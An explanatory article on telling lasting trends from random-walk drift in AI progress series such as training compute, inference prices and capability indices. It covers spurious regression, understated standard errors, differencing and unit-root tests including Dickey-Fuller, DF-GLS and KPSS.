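# Telling lasting trends from random drift in AI progress data

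## Two kinds of trend, and the data in which they are sought

A time series is a sequence of measurements of the same quantity at successive dates. Researchers who study progress in artificial intelligence (AI) track many of them, such as the computing power that developers use to train the largest models, the price of running a model, and scores on tests of ability. Many of these series change by large factors within a few years, and forecasters often fit a line to one and extend it to a future date. The reliability of such a forecast depends partly on the process that produced the series. Economists studied this problem long before AI data existed, and most of the tools come from their work on national income, prices and the cost of technologies.

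Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-4 (March 2023) about 2 × 10²⁵, Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra (December 2023) about 5 × 10²⁵, and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) about 5 × 10²⁶. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, these four points lie close to a straight line.

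A straight line on such a scale means a constant logarithmic growth rate, which is the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. The logarithmic growth rate is then ln 5, or about 1.61 per year, and compute doubles every 5.2 months.

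Epoch AI tested on past models how well the trend in training compute could be extrapolated. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4× a year leads to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of Gemini Ultra, and growth of 5× a year leads to 8 × 10²⁵. The estimate for the actual model falls between the two. But those growth rates came from data that included these models. With only the models released up to June 2020, the fitted rates ranged from about 3× to about 7× a year, depending on which models counted. Over three and a half years, the gap between those rates compounds to a factor of nearly 20.

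Even a forecaster who knew the slope exactly would have to judge what the series will do after it moves off its trend line.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

No real series sits exactly on a line. A shock is the random part of a value, or of a change in value, that the trend does not account for. For example, a training run may be delayed by six months, or a developer may buy far more chips than expected from its past spending. In the simplest models, shocks average zero and earlier shocks do not help predict later ones.

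Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. If the autocorrelation at a lag of one year is positive, high values tend to follow high values. If it is negative, high values tend to follow low ones. A series whose autocorrelations are all zero is called white noise.

A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not depend on the date. Stock (1994), in *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, gives two definitions. A series is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values is the same wherever the run begins. It is covariance stationary if its mean, its variance and its covariances with its own past exist and stay the same over time. The logarithm of training compute is not stationary, since its average level rises every year. An analyst therefore has to work out what to remove from it to leave a stationary series.

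Let y(t) be the logarithm of the quantity in year t. The simplest model with a fixed path is:

y(t) = a + bt + e(t)

Here a is the starting level, b is the growth rate and e(t) is that year's shock. Subtract the line a + bt, and only the shocks remain, which are stationary. This is a trend-stationary series. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + b + e(t)

In this model b is the drift, the average change per year, and the standard deviation of e(t) is the volatility. Economists also call this series difference-stationary because subtracting the previous year's value from each value makes it stationary, while subtracting a line does not. Agiakloglou credits both names to Nelson and Plosser's *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (1982).

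The two equations look alike, and with no shocks they describe the same line. They differ in where each year's growth begins. In the trend-stationary model, the expected value for next year lies on the line, whatever happened this year. In the random walk it lies b above the latest value. MATILDA's *Deterministic versus stochastic trends*, a tutorial on time series, shows the consequence by writing the random walk out one step at a time:

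y(1) = y(0) + b + e(1)

y(2) = y(1) + b + e(2) = y(0) + 2b + e(1) + e(2)

y(3) = y(2) + b + e(3) = y(0) + 3b + e(1) + e(2) + e(3)

After t years:

y(t) = y(0) + bt + e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)

The trend term bt is the same as before, but the sum of every shock since the start replaces the single current shock, so each shock affects the series permanently.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) makes this comparison for Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, and for similar trends in other technologies. Earlier work usually fitted a fixed line to the logarithm of cost. Farmer and Lafond instead model that logarithm as a random walk with drift, and report that this gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

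There is also middle ground between a shock that vanishes at once and one that never does. Let u(t) be the distance of the series from its line, and suppose that a fraction ρ of last year's distance survives into this year:

u(t) = ρu(t−1) + e(t)

A shock of size s then leaves ρᵏs after k years. After five years, about 3% of the shock remains if ρ is 0.5, and about 59% if ρ is 0.9. If ρ is exactly 1, the whole shock remains and the series has a unit root. A series with any ρ between 0 and 1 is trend-stationary, but it can take decades to return to its path if ρ is close to 1.

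The yearly changes offer one clue to which model applies. In the random walk they are b + e(t), so they scatter around the drift with no autocorrelation. In the simple trend-stationary model they are b + e(t) − e(t−1). Each shock is added to one year's change and subtracted from the next year's, so a rebound tends to follow a bad year. As MATILDA notes, this produces an autocorrelation of −0.5 at a lag of one year.

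### What one bad year does to a forecast

Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every year, reaching 800 in year 3. On trend, it would reach 1,600 in year 4, but it stays at 800. A forecaster knows that the underlying growth rate is still a doubling per year and wants to predict the value in year 9.

| Year | Trend-stationary forecast | Random-walk forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
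| 6 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 6,400 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 12,800 |
| 9 | 51,200 | 25,600 |

Under the trend-stationary model, the quantity should quadruple in year 5, combining the doubling missed in the lost year with the usual one. Under the random walk, it resumes doubling and stays one year behind the old line indefinitely. The growth rate is the same in both columns, but the forecasts for year 9 differ by a factor of two, as would those for year 50.

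The margins of error differ as well, and here the gap does widen with time. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, set out the calculation for a forecaster at year T who looks h years ahead and knows the true a and b. In the trend-stationary model, the forecast is a + b(T+h) and the outcome is the same expression plus e(T+h). The forecast error is therefore one shock, with variance σ², however distant the horizon. In the random walk, the forecast is y(T) + bh, and the error is the sum of all the shocks between now and then:

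e(T+1) + e(T+2) + … + e(T+h)

The variances of independent shocks add, so the variance of this error is hσ². The variance grows in proportion to the horizon h, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of h.

Suppose σ is 0.3 in both models and the shocks are normally distributed. One year ahead, both models give a 95% interval from the forecast divided by 1.8 to the forecast multiplied by 1.8. Five years ahead, the factor is still 1.8 under the trend-stationary model but 3.7 under the random walk. In the example above, the interval for year 9 is about 28,000 to 92,000 under the trend-stationary model and about 6,900 to 95,000 under the random walk. In practice, forecasters also have to estimate the growth rate, which adds an error that grows with the horizon under both models.

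Clements and Hendry calculate how much choosing the wrong model increases forecast error. If the series is really trend-stationary, a random-walk forecast has twice the expected squared error of the correct forecast at every horizon, because it starts from the latest value, which contains its own shock. If the series is really a random walk, forecasting from the original trend line multiplies the expected squared error by 1 + T/h, where T is the length of the data and h is the forecast horizon. With 20 years of data and a five-year horizon, the error is five times as large. These figures again assume known parameters. A line fitted to the data does less badly, because it partly follows the series as it wanders. Still, the comparison gives some reason to treat the random walk as the safer assumption when the evidence is unclear.

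### A slope that changes

Both models assume that b is constant, but it may change. A lasting change at a particular date is called a structural break. For example, a trend might have slope b₁ up to that date and slope b₂ after it, with ordinary fading shocks around each part. In a regime-switching model, the series moves at random times between a few states, each with its own growth rate, so an earlier rate can return.

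The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points per year among reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, compared with 6 points per year among other models. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and one of them, o1-mini, scored about 137. A forecaster who added 6 points a year to that score would have expected a record of about 147 by June 2026, but the actual record by then was about 162.

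A trend with a changing slope is hard to tell from a random walk, since both allow permanent shocks. Every shock is permanent in a random walk, whereas a trend with one break has a single event with a lasting effect, and all other shocks fade.

Analysts of AI data do not always compare the two kinds of trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight candidate curves on four measures of capability. The candidates include a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a quadratic, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. All eight are fixed functions of time fitted by least squares, and none is a random walk. The comparison can therefore show which fixed path fits best, but not whether the data follow a fixed path at all.

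### Three kinds of AI series

Training compute has the longest data series. Epoch AI has fitted trends to notable models from 2010 onwards, and defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out. New records are much rarer than new models. Epoch AI singles out four record-breaking runs between GPT-3 and the end of 2023: Megatron-Turing NLG, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Even with every notable model included, short stretches of data give an imprecise estimate of the growth rate. The estimate for February 2022 to May 2024 is 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI splits the growth into faster chips (1.4× a year), more chips (1.7×) and longer training (1.5×). Both temporary and lasting shocks seem plausible here. One unusually long training run need not affect the next, but a delay in building up a stock of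 chips could hold back every later run.

Series of costs and prices tend to be shorter. Farmer and Lafond's series for 53 technologies often have only 15 or 20 points, and series of AI prices are shorter still. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of a given level of performance up to February 2025, with four to nine points for each level. The price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from $60 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024. That series has nine points, spaced from nine days to nine months apart. Across all the performance levels, prices fell by between 9× and 900× per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates as low as about 3× a year, from work that used a different measure of cost. Hardware prices can also move unevenly. According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar of chip spending buys was nearly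 flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips took over.

Benchmark indices are the youngest of the three. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the ECI so that models can be compared over periods in which any one test would become too easy. The frontier series, or running record, in Epoch AI's data consists of ten non-reasoning models from March 2023 to February 2025 and thirteen reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. The other widely used index is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It expresses ability as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models released since 2019, but METR warns that it may measure a model late or not at all.

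Both equations above assume equal steps, but the records are unevenly spaced. Among the ECI records, one gap lasts 16 days and another lasts 352. If shocks arrive at a steady rate, a random walk should have about 22 times as much variance over the longer gap as over the shorter one. An analyst who treats each new record as one step would misjudge both the drift and the volatility. Converting the data to yearly values solves this but leaves only three or four points.

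### Trends over time and scaling laws

A scaling law can also appear as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the horizontal axis does not show dates. Researchers train a set of models by the same method at different scales, then fit a formula that relates performance or prediction error to compute, data or model size. Each observation is a training run, and the runs have no natural order in time, so the question of whether a shock fades or accumulates does not arise in the fit itself.

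It returns as soon as someone uses the law to forecast a date. Suppose that performance P depends on compute C as follows:

log P = c + k log C

Forecasting performance in 2030 with this equation requires a figure for compute in 2030. If log C is a random walk with drift b and volatility σ, then log P is also a random walk, with drift kb and volatility kσ. Even if the scaling law were exact, uncertainty about the path of compute would still make the performance forecast uncertain.

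Some charts fall between the two categories. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, plots METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's compute estimates instead of release dates, and finds a slope k of 0.694, which means that ten times the compute goes with about five times the task length. With compute growing fivefold a year, that slope implies that time horizons roughly triple each year. However, the later models in the plot generally benefited from better training methods as well as more compute. The slope probably includes some of the gains from better methods, so it cannot show what extra compute would achieve with the method held fixed.

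## Why a straight line fits drifting data so well

A random walk with drift tends to lie close to a fitted line, as does a series that follows a fixed path, so a close fit does little to show which of the two an AI series is. If the series is a random walk, the usual standard-error formula also makes the fitted growth rate look several times more precise than it is.

Analysts usually fit such lines by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. R-squared, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in the series that the line accounts for. The standard error of the slope estimates how far the fitted slope typically falls from the true one, and the t-ratio is the slope divided by its standard error. If the true slope is zero, a t-ratio beyond about ±2 should occur 5% of the time, so analysts call such a result significant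 at the 5% level. The ordinary formula for the standard error assumes that the deviations from the line are independent.

### Spurious regression

In a spurious regression, the usual statistics indicate a relationship between unrelated series. The statistician Udny Yule studied this problem in the 1920s. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) describes how he shuffled playing cards to produce independent series of random numbers. The correlations between these series stayed close to zero. When he used series that keep a running total of random shocks, as a random walk does, the correlations were often close to one.

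Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how badly the ordinary t-test fails on random walks. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 points long, and regressed one on the other. A sound test would have given a significant result for about 5% of the pairs, but the t-test gave one for about three quarters. The t-ratios averaged 4.5 in size instead of the expected 0.8, which implies that the standard errors were too small by a factor of 5.6. When they regressed a random walk on five unrelated ones, they found a significant relationship 96% of the time, with an average R-squared of 0.59.

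A random walk that has moved up tends to stay up for a while, so neighbouring points largely repeat the same information. Fifty points from a random walk provide far less evidence than fifty independent points, but the ordinary formula treats them as equivalent. The same problem affects a regression of benchmark scores on training compute, since both have risen over time.

### Regressing a random walk on time

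A trend line is a regression with the date as the explanatory variable. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) found that when the series is a random walk with no drift, R-squared is around 0.44 regardless of the length of the series, even though the true slope is zero. Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, found a similar median R-squared of 0.42 in 1,000 simulated random walks of 150 points. A test at the 10% level found a trend in 91% of them.

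More data does not help because a random walk looks the same at every scale. Let σ be the volatility and T the number of evenly spaced points. The variance of the walk around its own mean averages about σ²T/6, and its variance around the fitted line averages about σ²T/15. Both grow in proportion to T, so the line accounts for the same share of the variance as T increases.

The deviations from the line are misleading too. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that these deviations appear to follow a cycle with a period of about 0.83 times the length of the series. In 12 years of data, the apparent cycle lasts about ten years. An analyst might read it as a slowdown followed by a recovery, although the series has no cycle.

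Most AI series have strong drift, which pushes R-squared towards 1. With drift b per period, the steady rise contributes about b²T²/12 to the variance of the series, while the variance around the fitted line is still only σ²T/15. The unexplained share is therefore roughly:

1 − R² ≈ 0.8σ² / (b²T)

This shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer. Suppose a quantity grows fivefold a year, so that b is 1.61, and σ is 0.5. With 17 yearly points, R-squared is about 0.996 on average, both for a random walk with this drift and for a trend-stationary series with the same growth rate and shocks of the same size. With fewer than 13 points, the random walk lies closer to its fitted line on average than the trend-stationary series does, because its shocks have had little time to accumulate and the line absorbs part of what has accumulated.

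Ventosa-Santaulària describes a counterargument from the econometrician Peter Phillips that such a line need not be a mistake. Phillips showed that functions of time with random coefficients can represent the path of a random walk, and on this view the fitted line is a legitimate description of the path so far. But if the line's slope depends on the particular shocks that occurred, the next stretch of data will have a different slope.

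### How far the standard error is off

The fitted slope is a weighted average of the changes from one point to the next. The k-th change gets a weight proportional to k(T − k), so changes in the middle of the series count most. In a random walk, each change is the drift plus an independent shock with variance σ². Adding up the squared weights gives the true variance of the slope, which for large T is about:

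6σ² / (5T)

Phillips and Durlauf (1988) proved this result in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, and Marmol and Velasco (2002) restated it in *Trend stationarity versus long-range dependence in time series analysis*. The result holds with or without drift, because drift only adds a straight line that the regression recovers exactly.

The ordinary formula instead divides the variance around the fitted line by the sum of squared deviations of the dates from their mean, which is about T³/12. For a random walk, this gives on average:

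(σ²T/15) × (12/T³) = 0.8σ² / T²

The slope's true variance is about 1.5T times the ordinary estimate, so the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of about √(1.5T), or roughly five at T = 17. Without the large-sample approximation, the factor is 3.6 for 10 points, 4.8 for 17 and 7.6 for 40. Phillips's *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* shows a similar problem in regressions between unrelated random walks, where the t-ratios grow without limit as data accumulate.

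In 88% of Marmol and Velasco's simulated random walks with 100 points, the ordinary 5% test found a trend that did not exist. Adding drift to a random walk does not change the error in the estimated slope, so a nominal 95% interval for the growth rate of a drifting series would also miss the true rate 88% of the time. With 17 points, it would miss about two-thirds of the time.

In the example with fivefold growth and a volatility of 0.5, the ordinary 95% interval runs from about 4.7× to 5.3× a year, while an interval based on the true variance runs from 3.9× to 6.5×. After five years, the levels implied by the two ends differ by a factor of 1.8 for the first interval and about 14 for the second.

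Stock and Watson fitted one line to US national output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, then extended both to the late 1980s. The forecasts were far from each other and from actual output, and their error bands did not reflect the range of possible outcomes.

Adding more points within the same period makes the false precision worse. If an analyst replaces yearly data with half-yearly data, the ordinary standard error falls by a factor of about 1.4, but the true error hardly changes because it depends on how many years the series covers. The 23 record-setting models in Epoch AI's capability data span little more than three years. If the underlying series is a random walk, adding more models from those years would hardly improve the estimate of its drift.

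### Checking the residuals

The Durbin-Watson statistic is a common check for dependence between residuals, the deviations of the points from the fitted line. If u(t) is the residual at time t, the statistic is:

d = Σ[u(t) − u(t−1)]² / Σu(t)²

The Durbin-Watson statistic, d, is close to 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when each residual nearly equals the one before. In Granger and Newbold's regressions of one random walk on another, d averaged 0.32. They argued that an equation with a low d is misspecified, however high its R-squared. Phillips and Durlauf similarly found that standard F tests are poor at distinguishing a trend from a random walk, but that the Durbin-Watson statistic is a valuable measure of stationarity.

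The d statistic is much less useful in short series. For a random walk regressed on time, d averages about 1.0 with 17 points and about 1.5 with 10. With independent shocks around a fixed line, 10 points give an average of about 2.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the values from the two processes overlap considerably at that length. Slowly fading shocks also lower d, as does fitting a straight line to a trend that bends, so a low d does not prove that there is a unit root. Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, found that spurious regression also arises between stationary series with enough positive autocorrelation.

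### Correcting the standard error

Autocorrelation-robust standard errors leave the fitted line unchanged but use a different formula for its precision. The formula estimates how strongly residuals are correlated with earlier residuals and widens the margin of error accordingly. This works when the correlation fades quickly compared with the length of the series, but in a random walk it does not fade. Fitting the line also removes from the residuals much of the slow movement that the correction is meant to detect.

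Ventosa-Santaulària simulated pairs of unrelated random walks with 50 points and found that robust standard errors reduced the false positive rate only from 68% to 57%. Marmol and Velasco tried a related correction on single random walks regressed on time. With 100 points, it cut the false positive rate from 88% to between 55% and 58%. Judging by their simulations, the threshold for a significant t-ratio would have to rise from 2 to about 10 to bring the rate down to 5%. An analyst can use that threshold only after deciding that the series is a random walk.

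Other methods estimate ρ, the fraction of each deviation that survives into the next period, and subtract ρ times the previous value from each value before fitting the trend. Nelson and Kang found that one such method, the Cochrane-Orcutt correction, only partly removes the bias towards finding a trend. One difficulty is that estimates of ρ tend to be too low when its true value is 1, as Enders (2014) explains in *Models with Trend*. In *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*, Canjels and Watson (1994) prefer the Prais-Winsten method, which also uses the first observation. They built intervals that allow for uncertainty about ρ. For growth in income per person, these intervals were wide for most of the 128 countries they studied, each with at least 20 yearly observations.

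### Estimating growth from differences

If the series is a random walk, the simplest remedy is to analyze its changes from one period to the next. Their average estimates the drift, and because the shocks are independent, the ordinary formula for the standard error of an average applies. Granger and Newbold found that regressions between the changes of unrelated random walks gave false positives between 2% and 10% of the time, close to the intended rate.

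They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) for 1947 to 1962. In levels, the corrected R-squared was 0.99 and d was 0.59. In changes, the corrected R-squared was −0.03, which means the equation explained nothing.

Averaging the changes has a surprising consequence:

[(y(2) − y(1)) + (y(3) − y(2)) + … + (y(T) − y(T−1))] / (T−1) = [y(T) − y(1)] / (T−1)

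The average change depends only on the first and last points, because every value in between cancels. For a random walk, this loses no information about the drift. The changes are equally noisy, so the best average gives them equal weight, whereas the fitted line gives most weight to those in the middle. The values in between are still needed to estimate the volatility, and hence the margin of error. Canjels and Watson note that the fitted line is five-sixths as efficient as the average change when there is a unit root. The fitted growth rate is therefore quite good, and the main problem is its standard error.

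The average change depends only on the first and last points, which is a serious weakness if the series is trend-stationary. One unusually large training run at the end of the data would raise the estimate even if its effect were temporary. With 17 points and independent shocks around a fixed line, the average change has about three times the variance of the fitted slope. The ordinary formula for its standard error is also too cautious, because it ignores the rebound that tends to follow a bad year and so gives a value about four times too large.

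Differencing is therefore the safer choice when the type of trend is unclear, though it gives some series a wider interval than they need. Granger and Newbold recommended it for highly autocorrelated series, but warned against treating it as a universal solution and suggested fitting models in both levels and changes. When AI records are unevenly spaced, the analyst should divide the total change by the elapsed time, not by the number of steps.

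### Why resampling the points does not help

The bootstrap estimates a margin of error by simulation instead of a formula. In the simplest version, an analyst draws a new sample from the original points, with some points appearing more than once and others not at all, and fits a line to it. The analyst repeats both steps thousands of times and uses the spread of the slopes as the margin of error. Epoch AI uses a bootstrap for its capability trend.

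Resampling points individually assumes that their deviations from the line are independent, as the ordinary formula does. Suppose a shock in the fifth year of a random walk raises every later value. Each new sample is drawn from the same raised values, so none of them shows what the slope would have been without the shock. For a random walk regressed on time, the spread of the resampled slopes is close to the ordinary standard error. With 17 points, it is again too small by a factor of nearly five, and drawing more samples does not correct it.

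Resampling blocks of neighbouring points preserves some of the dependence, but the blocks have to be long compared with the time shocks take to fade. Seventeen points yield few such blocks, and in a random walk the shocks never fade. Resampling the changes and adding them up into new paths gives the right spread for a random walk. For a trend-stationary series, the same method removes the tendency of good years to follow bad ones and so overstates the error. The analyst therefore has to choose between the two models before running the bootstrap.

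## Unit-root tests, and what they can detect in a short series

Economists developed unit-root tests to decide whether a series is a random walk or returns to a fixed path. The tests work well on long series, but with 25 points they usually fail to recognise a series that returns to its path unless most of each shock disappears within one period.

A unit-root test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst keeps unless the data would be very unlikely under it. At the 5% level, a sound test rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. A test's power is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. When power is low, a failure to reject is weak evidence for the null hypothesis, because that result was likely whether the hypothesis was true or false.

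### The Dickey-Fuller test

David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published the best-known unit-root test in 1979. It builds on the earlier model in which a fraction ρ of each year's deviation from the line carries over to the next: y(t) = a + bt + u(t), with u(t) = ρu(t−1) + e(t).

Last year's deviation, u(t−1), equals y(t−1) − a − b(t−1). Substituting this into the equations and subtracting y(t−1) from both sides gives an equation for the yearly change, Δy(t) = y(t) − y(t−1):

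Δy(t) = α + βt + γy(t−1) + e(t)

Here γ = ρ − 1, β = b(1 − ρ) and α = a(1 − ρ) + bρ. If ρ is 1, γ and β are zero and α equals b, which leaves a random walk with drift. If ρ is 0.6, γ is −0.4, and 40% of any gap between the series and its trend line tends to close each year. A series one unit above its line therefore tends to grow by 0.4 units less than usual the next year.

Under the null hypothesis, γ is zero and the series has a unit root. The analyst fits the equation by least squares and rejects the null if the t-ratio for γ is far enough below zero.

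The regression needs the time trend βt whenever the series is clearly growing. Without it, the test would compare a random walk with a series that returns to a constant level, which nobody proposes for training compute. Enders reports Campbell and Perron's result that if the regression omits a real trend, the test's power falls towards zero as the sample grows. An unnecessary trend term also reduces power somewhat, so analysts should not add one by default.

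### Why Student's t does not apply

In an ordinary regression with 25 observations and three coefficients, a t-ratio below −1.72 would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. That threshold comes from Student's t distribution, which does not describe the t-ratio for γ when the series has a unit root. The explanatory variable y(t−1) is then a running total of past shocks. The line is also fitted to whatever path the random walk took, so the walk appears to keep returning to the line, and estimates of ρ tend to be too low when the true value is 1.

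Dickey and Fuller found the correct thresholds by simulation. In Enders's version of the procedure, a computer draws 100 random shocks, adds them up into a random walk, fits the regression and records the t-ratio. It does this 10,000 times. With a constant but no trend in the regression, the t-ratios averaged −1.53 instead of zero, and 5% of them fell below about −2.89. Adding a trend to the regression lowers the 5% threshold to −3.45.

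The thresholds also depend on the length of the series. MacKinnon (1990), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, summarised very large simulations in formulas that cover any sample size. In a 2010 update he simulated 30 sample sizes between 20 and 1,400, with 500 rounds of 200,000 series for each. With a trend in the regression, his formula for the 5% threshold is:

−3.4105 − 4.390/T − 9.04/T² − 45.4/T³

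T is the number of changes in the regression, which is one less than the number of data points. His formulas for the three usual significance levels give these values:

| Changes in the regression | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −3.27 | −3.66 | −4.50 |
| 25 | −3.24 | −3.60 | −4.37 |
| 50 | −3.18 | −3.50 | −4.15 |
| 100 | −3.15 | −3.46 | −4.05 |
| No limit | −3.13 | −3.41 | −3.96 |

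An analyst who used −1.72 instead of −3.60 would reject a true random walk well over half the time. MacKinnon notes that his values are strictly valid only for independent, normally distributed shocks.

Even with the right thresholds, the result can depend on which test is used. Dickey and Fuller tested a quarterly index of US industrial production from 1950 to 1977. They estimated γ at −0.119 with a standard error of 0.033, which gave a t-ratio of −3.61, so they could reject a unit root at the 5% level. But a random walk with drift requires both γ and β to be zero. When they tested both conditions jointly on the same regression, the statistic was 6.34, below the threshold of 6.49, so they could not reject a random walk with drift.

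### Lagged changes and their cost

The basic test assumes that shocks are independent from one period to the next. In practice, a shortage of chips might hold back the growth of training compute for two years in a row. The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test handles this by adding earlier changes to the regression:

Δy(t) = α + βt + γy(t−1) + δ₁Δy(t−1) + … + δₚΔy(t−p) + e(t)

The lagged changes account for the short-run pattern, so γ measures only the pull back towards the trend line. Including them does not change the thresholds for long series.

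If p, the number of lags, is too small, autocorrelation remains in the residuals and distorts the estimate of γ and its standard error. If p is too large, the test loses power, since each extra lag uses up one observation and adds one more coefficient to estimate. Ng and Perron cite simulations in which the number of lags was strongly linked to both false rejections and lost power. An ADF test can therefore indicate a unit root at one lag length and not at another.

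Enders recommends starting with many lags and removing the last one until the last remaining lag is significant. Starting with none and stopping at the first insignificant lag tends to leave too few. But starting with many lags is hardly possible in a short series. Arltová and Fedorová (2016), in *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length*, cite a common rule from the econometrician William Schwert for the maximum number of lags:

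p(max) = 12 × (T/100)^¼

For 25 data points, the rule allows eight lags, which leaves 16 usable observations to estimate 11 coefficients. For 17 data points, it allows seven lags, which leaves nine observations for ten coefficients, too few to fit the regression. An analyst with yearly AI data has room for only one or two lags and little way to check whether they are enough.

### Nelson and Plosser's results

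The test became central to economics in 1982, when Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser applied it to 14 long annual series for the United States. Many economists had thought of recessions as temporary departures from a steadily growing path. Nelson and Plosser could not reject a unit root in 13 of the 14 series, as Stock recounts. The exception was the unemployment rate. Enders reproduces four of their results:

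| Series | Estimate of γ | t-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real national product | −0.175 | −2.99 |
| Nominal national product | −0.101 | −2.32 |
| Industrial production | −0.165 | −2.53 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.294 | −3.55 |

Only the last t-ratio lies beyond the 5% threshold of about −3.45.

If output is a random walk, recessions lower it permanently. According to Stock, many economists took the results as support for theories that attribute business cycles to real causes with lasting effects, such as changes in technology.

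But the test did not show that output has a unit root. Taken at face value, the estimate for real national product means that 17.5% of any gap from the trend line closes each year, so half of it closes in less than four years. Nelson and Plosser's data were compatible with both a random walk and a series that returns to its trend line at that speed.

### Phillips-Perron and DF-GLS

In 1988, Peter Phillips and Pierre Perron proposed a version of the ADF test that keeps its null hypothesis but leaves out the lagged changes. The analyst runs the basic Dickey-Fuller regression, estimates how strongly its residuals are autocorrelated, and uses that estimate to correct the t-ratio. With no autocorrelation, the result is the ordinary Dickey-Fuller statistic. The test has fewer coefficients to estimate, but the theory behind the correction assumes a long series.

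Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock, in *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, addressed a different weakness. The Dickey-Fuller regression has to estimate the trend line and the pull towards it at the same time, and it estimates the line badly when shocks fade slowly. Their test, known as DF-GLS, separates the two tasks:

1. Choose a value of ρ close to 1. With a trend, this is 1 − 13.5/T, or 0.73 for 50 observations.
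2. Subtract that fraction of the previous value from each value of the series. Do the same to the constant and the time trend, and leave the first observation as it is.
3. Regress the transformed series on the transformed constant and trend to estimate the line.
4. Subtract this line from the original series and run a Dickey-Fuller regression on what remains, with no constant or trend.

The better estimate of the line makes the threshold easier to meet. At the 5% level with 50 observations, it is −3.19, compared with −3.50 for the ordinary test.

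Enders shows the difference on 200 artificial observations that return to a rising line with a ρ of 0.95. The ordinary test gives a t-ratio of −3.12 and misses its threshold for rejecting a unit root, while DF-GLS gives −3.15 and passes its own. Of two further variants, one rejects the unit root and the other does not, each by a margin of less than 0.03. The series was constructed to be trend-stationary, so two of the four tests give the wrong result.

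Some of the power DF-GLS gains depends on the series starting close to its trend. Elliott later proposed a version that drops this assumption but has somewhat less power. The assumption may be doubtful for AI data, because analysts often start a series at a famous model, which may be famous because it was far above the trend. Pantula, Gonzalez-Farias and Fuller (1994), in *A Comparison of Unit-Root Test Criteria*, used simulations to show that several newer tests based on other estimators had more power than the least-squares version.

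### KPSS, a test with the opposite null hypothesis

All of these tests presume a unit root until the data contradict it. In 1992, Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin proposed a test, now known as KPSS, that presumes the reverse. They describe a series as a line, a random walk and a fading shock added together:

y(t) = a + bt + r(t) + e(t)

r(t) = r(t−1) + v(t)

The null hypothesis is that the variance of v(t) is zero. In that case r(t) never moves, and the series is trend-stationary.

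To run the test, the analyst fits a line and adds up the residuals from the first date to each later date. Call this running total S(t). If shocks fade, positive and negative residuals soon cancel and S(t) stays small. In a random walk, the series spends long periods on one side of the line, so S(t) becomes large. The statistic is:

KPSS = ΣS(t)² / (T²ω²)

Here ω² estimates the variance of the residuals, allowing for autocorrelation. When the test includes a trend, a test statistic above 0.146 rejects trend-stationarity at the 5% level. The analyst must choose how many autocorrelations to include in ω², which raises the same difficulty as choosing lags in an ADF test. Including too few leads the analyst to mistake slowly fading shocks for a random walk, while including too many reduces the test's power to detect a real one.

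Analysts often run ADF and KPSS together, which has four possible outcomes:

| ADF result | KPSS result | What the analyst can say |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a unit root | Does not reject trend-stationarity | The evidence favours a trend-stationary series |
| Does not reject | Rejects | The evidence favours a unit root |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | The data are compatible with both |
| Rejects | Rejects | Neither model fits as specified |

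The first two outcomes can both mislead, even though they look decisive. The pattern that favours a unit root may also come from a trend-stationary series whose shocks fade slowly, or from a series with a trend break that the tests don't account for. Measurement noise can make a series with a unit root look trend-stationary, because an error in one year's value reverses in the next, which looks like a return to the trend.

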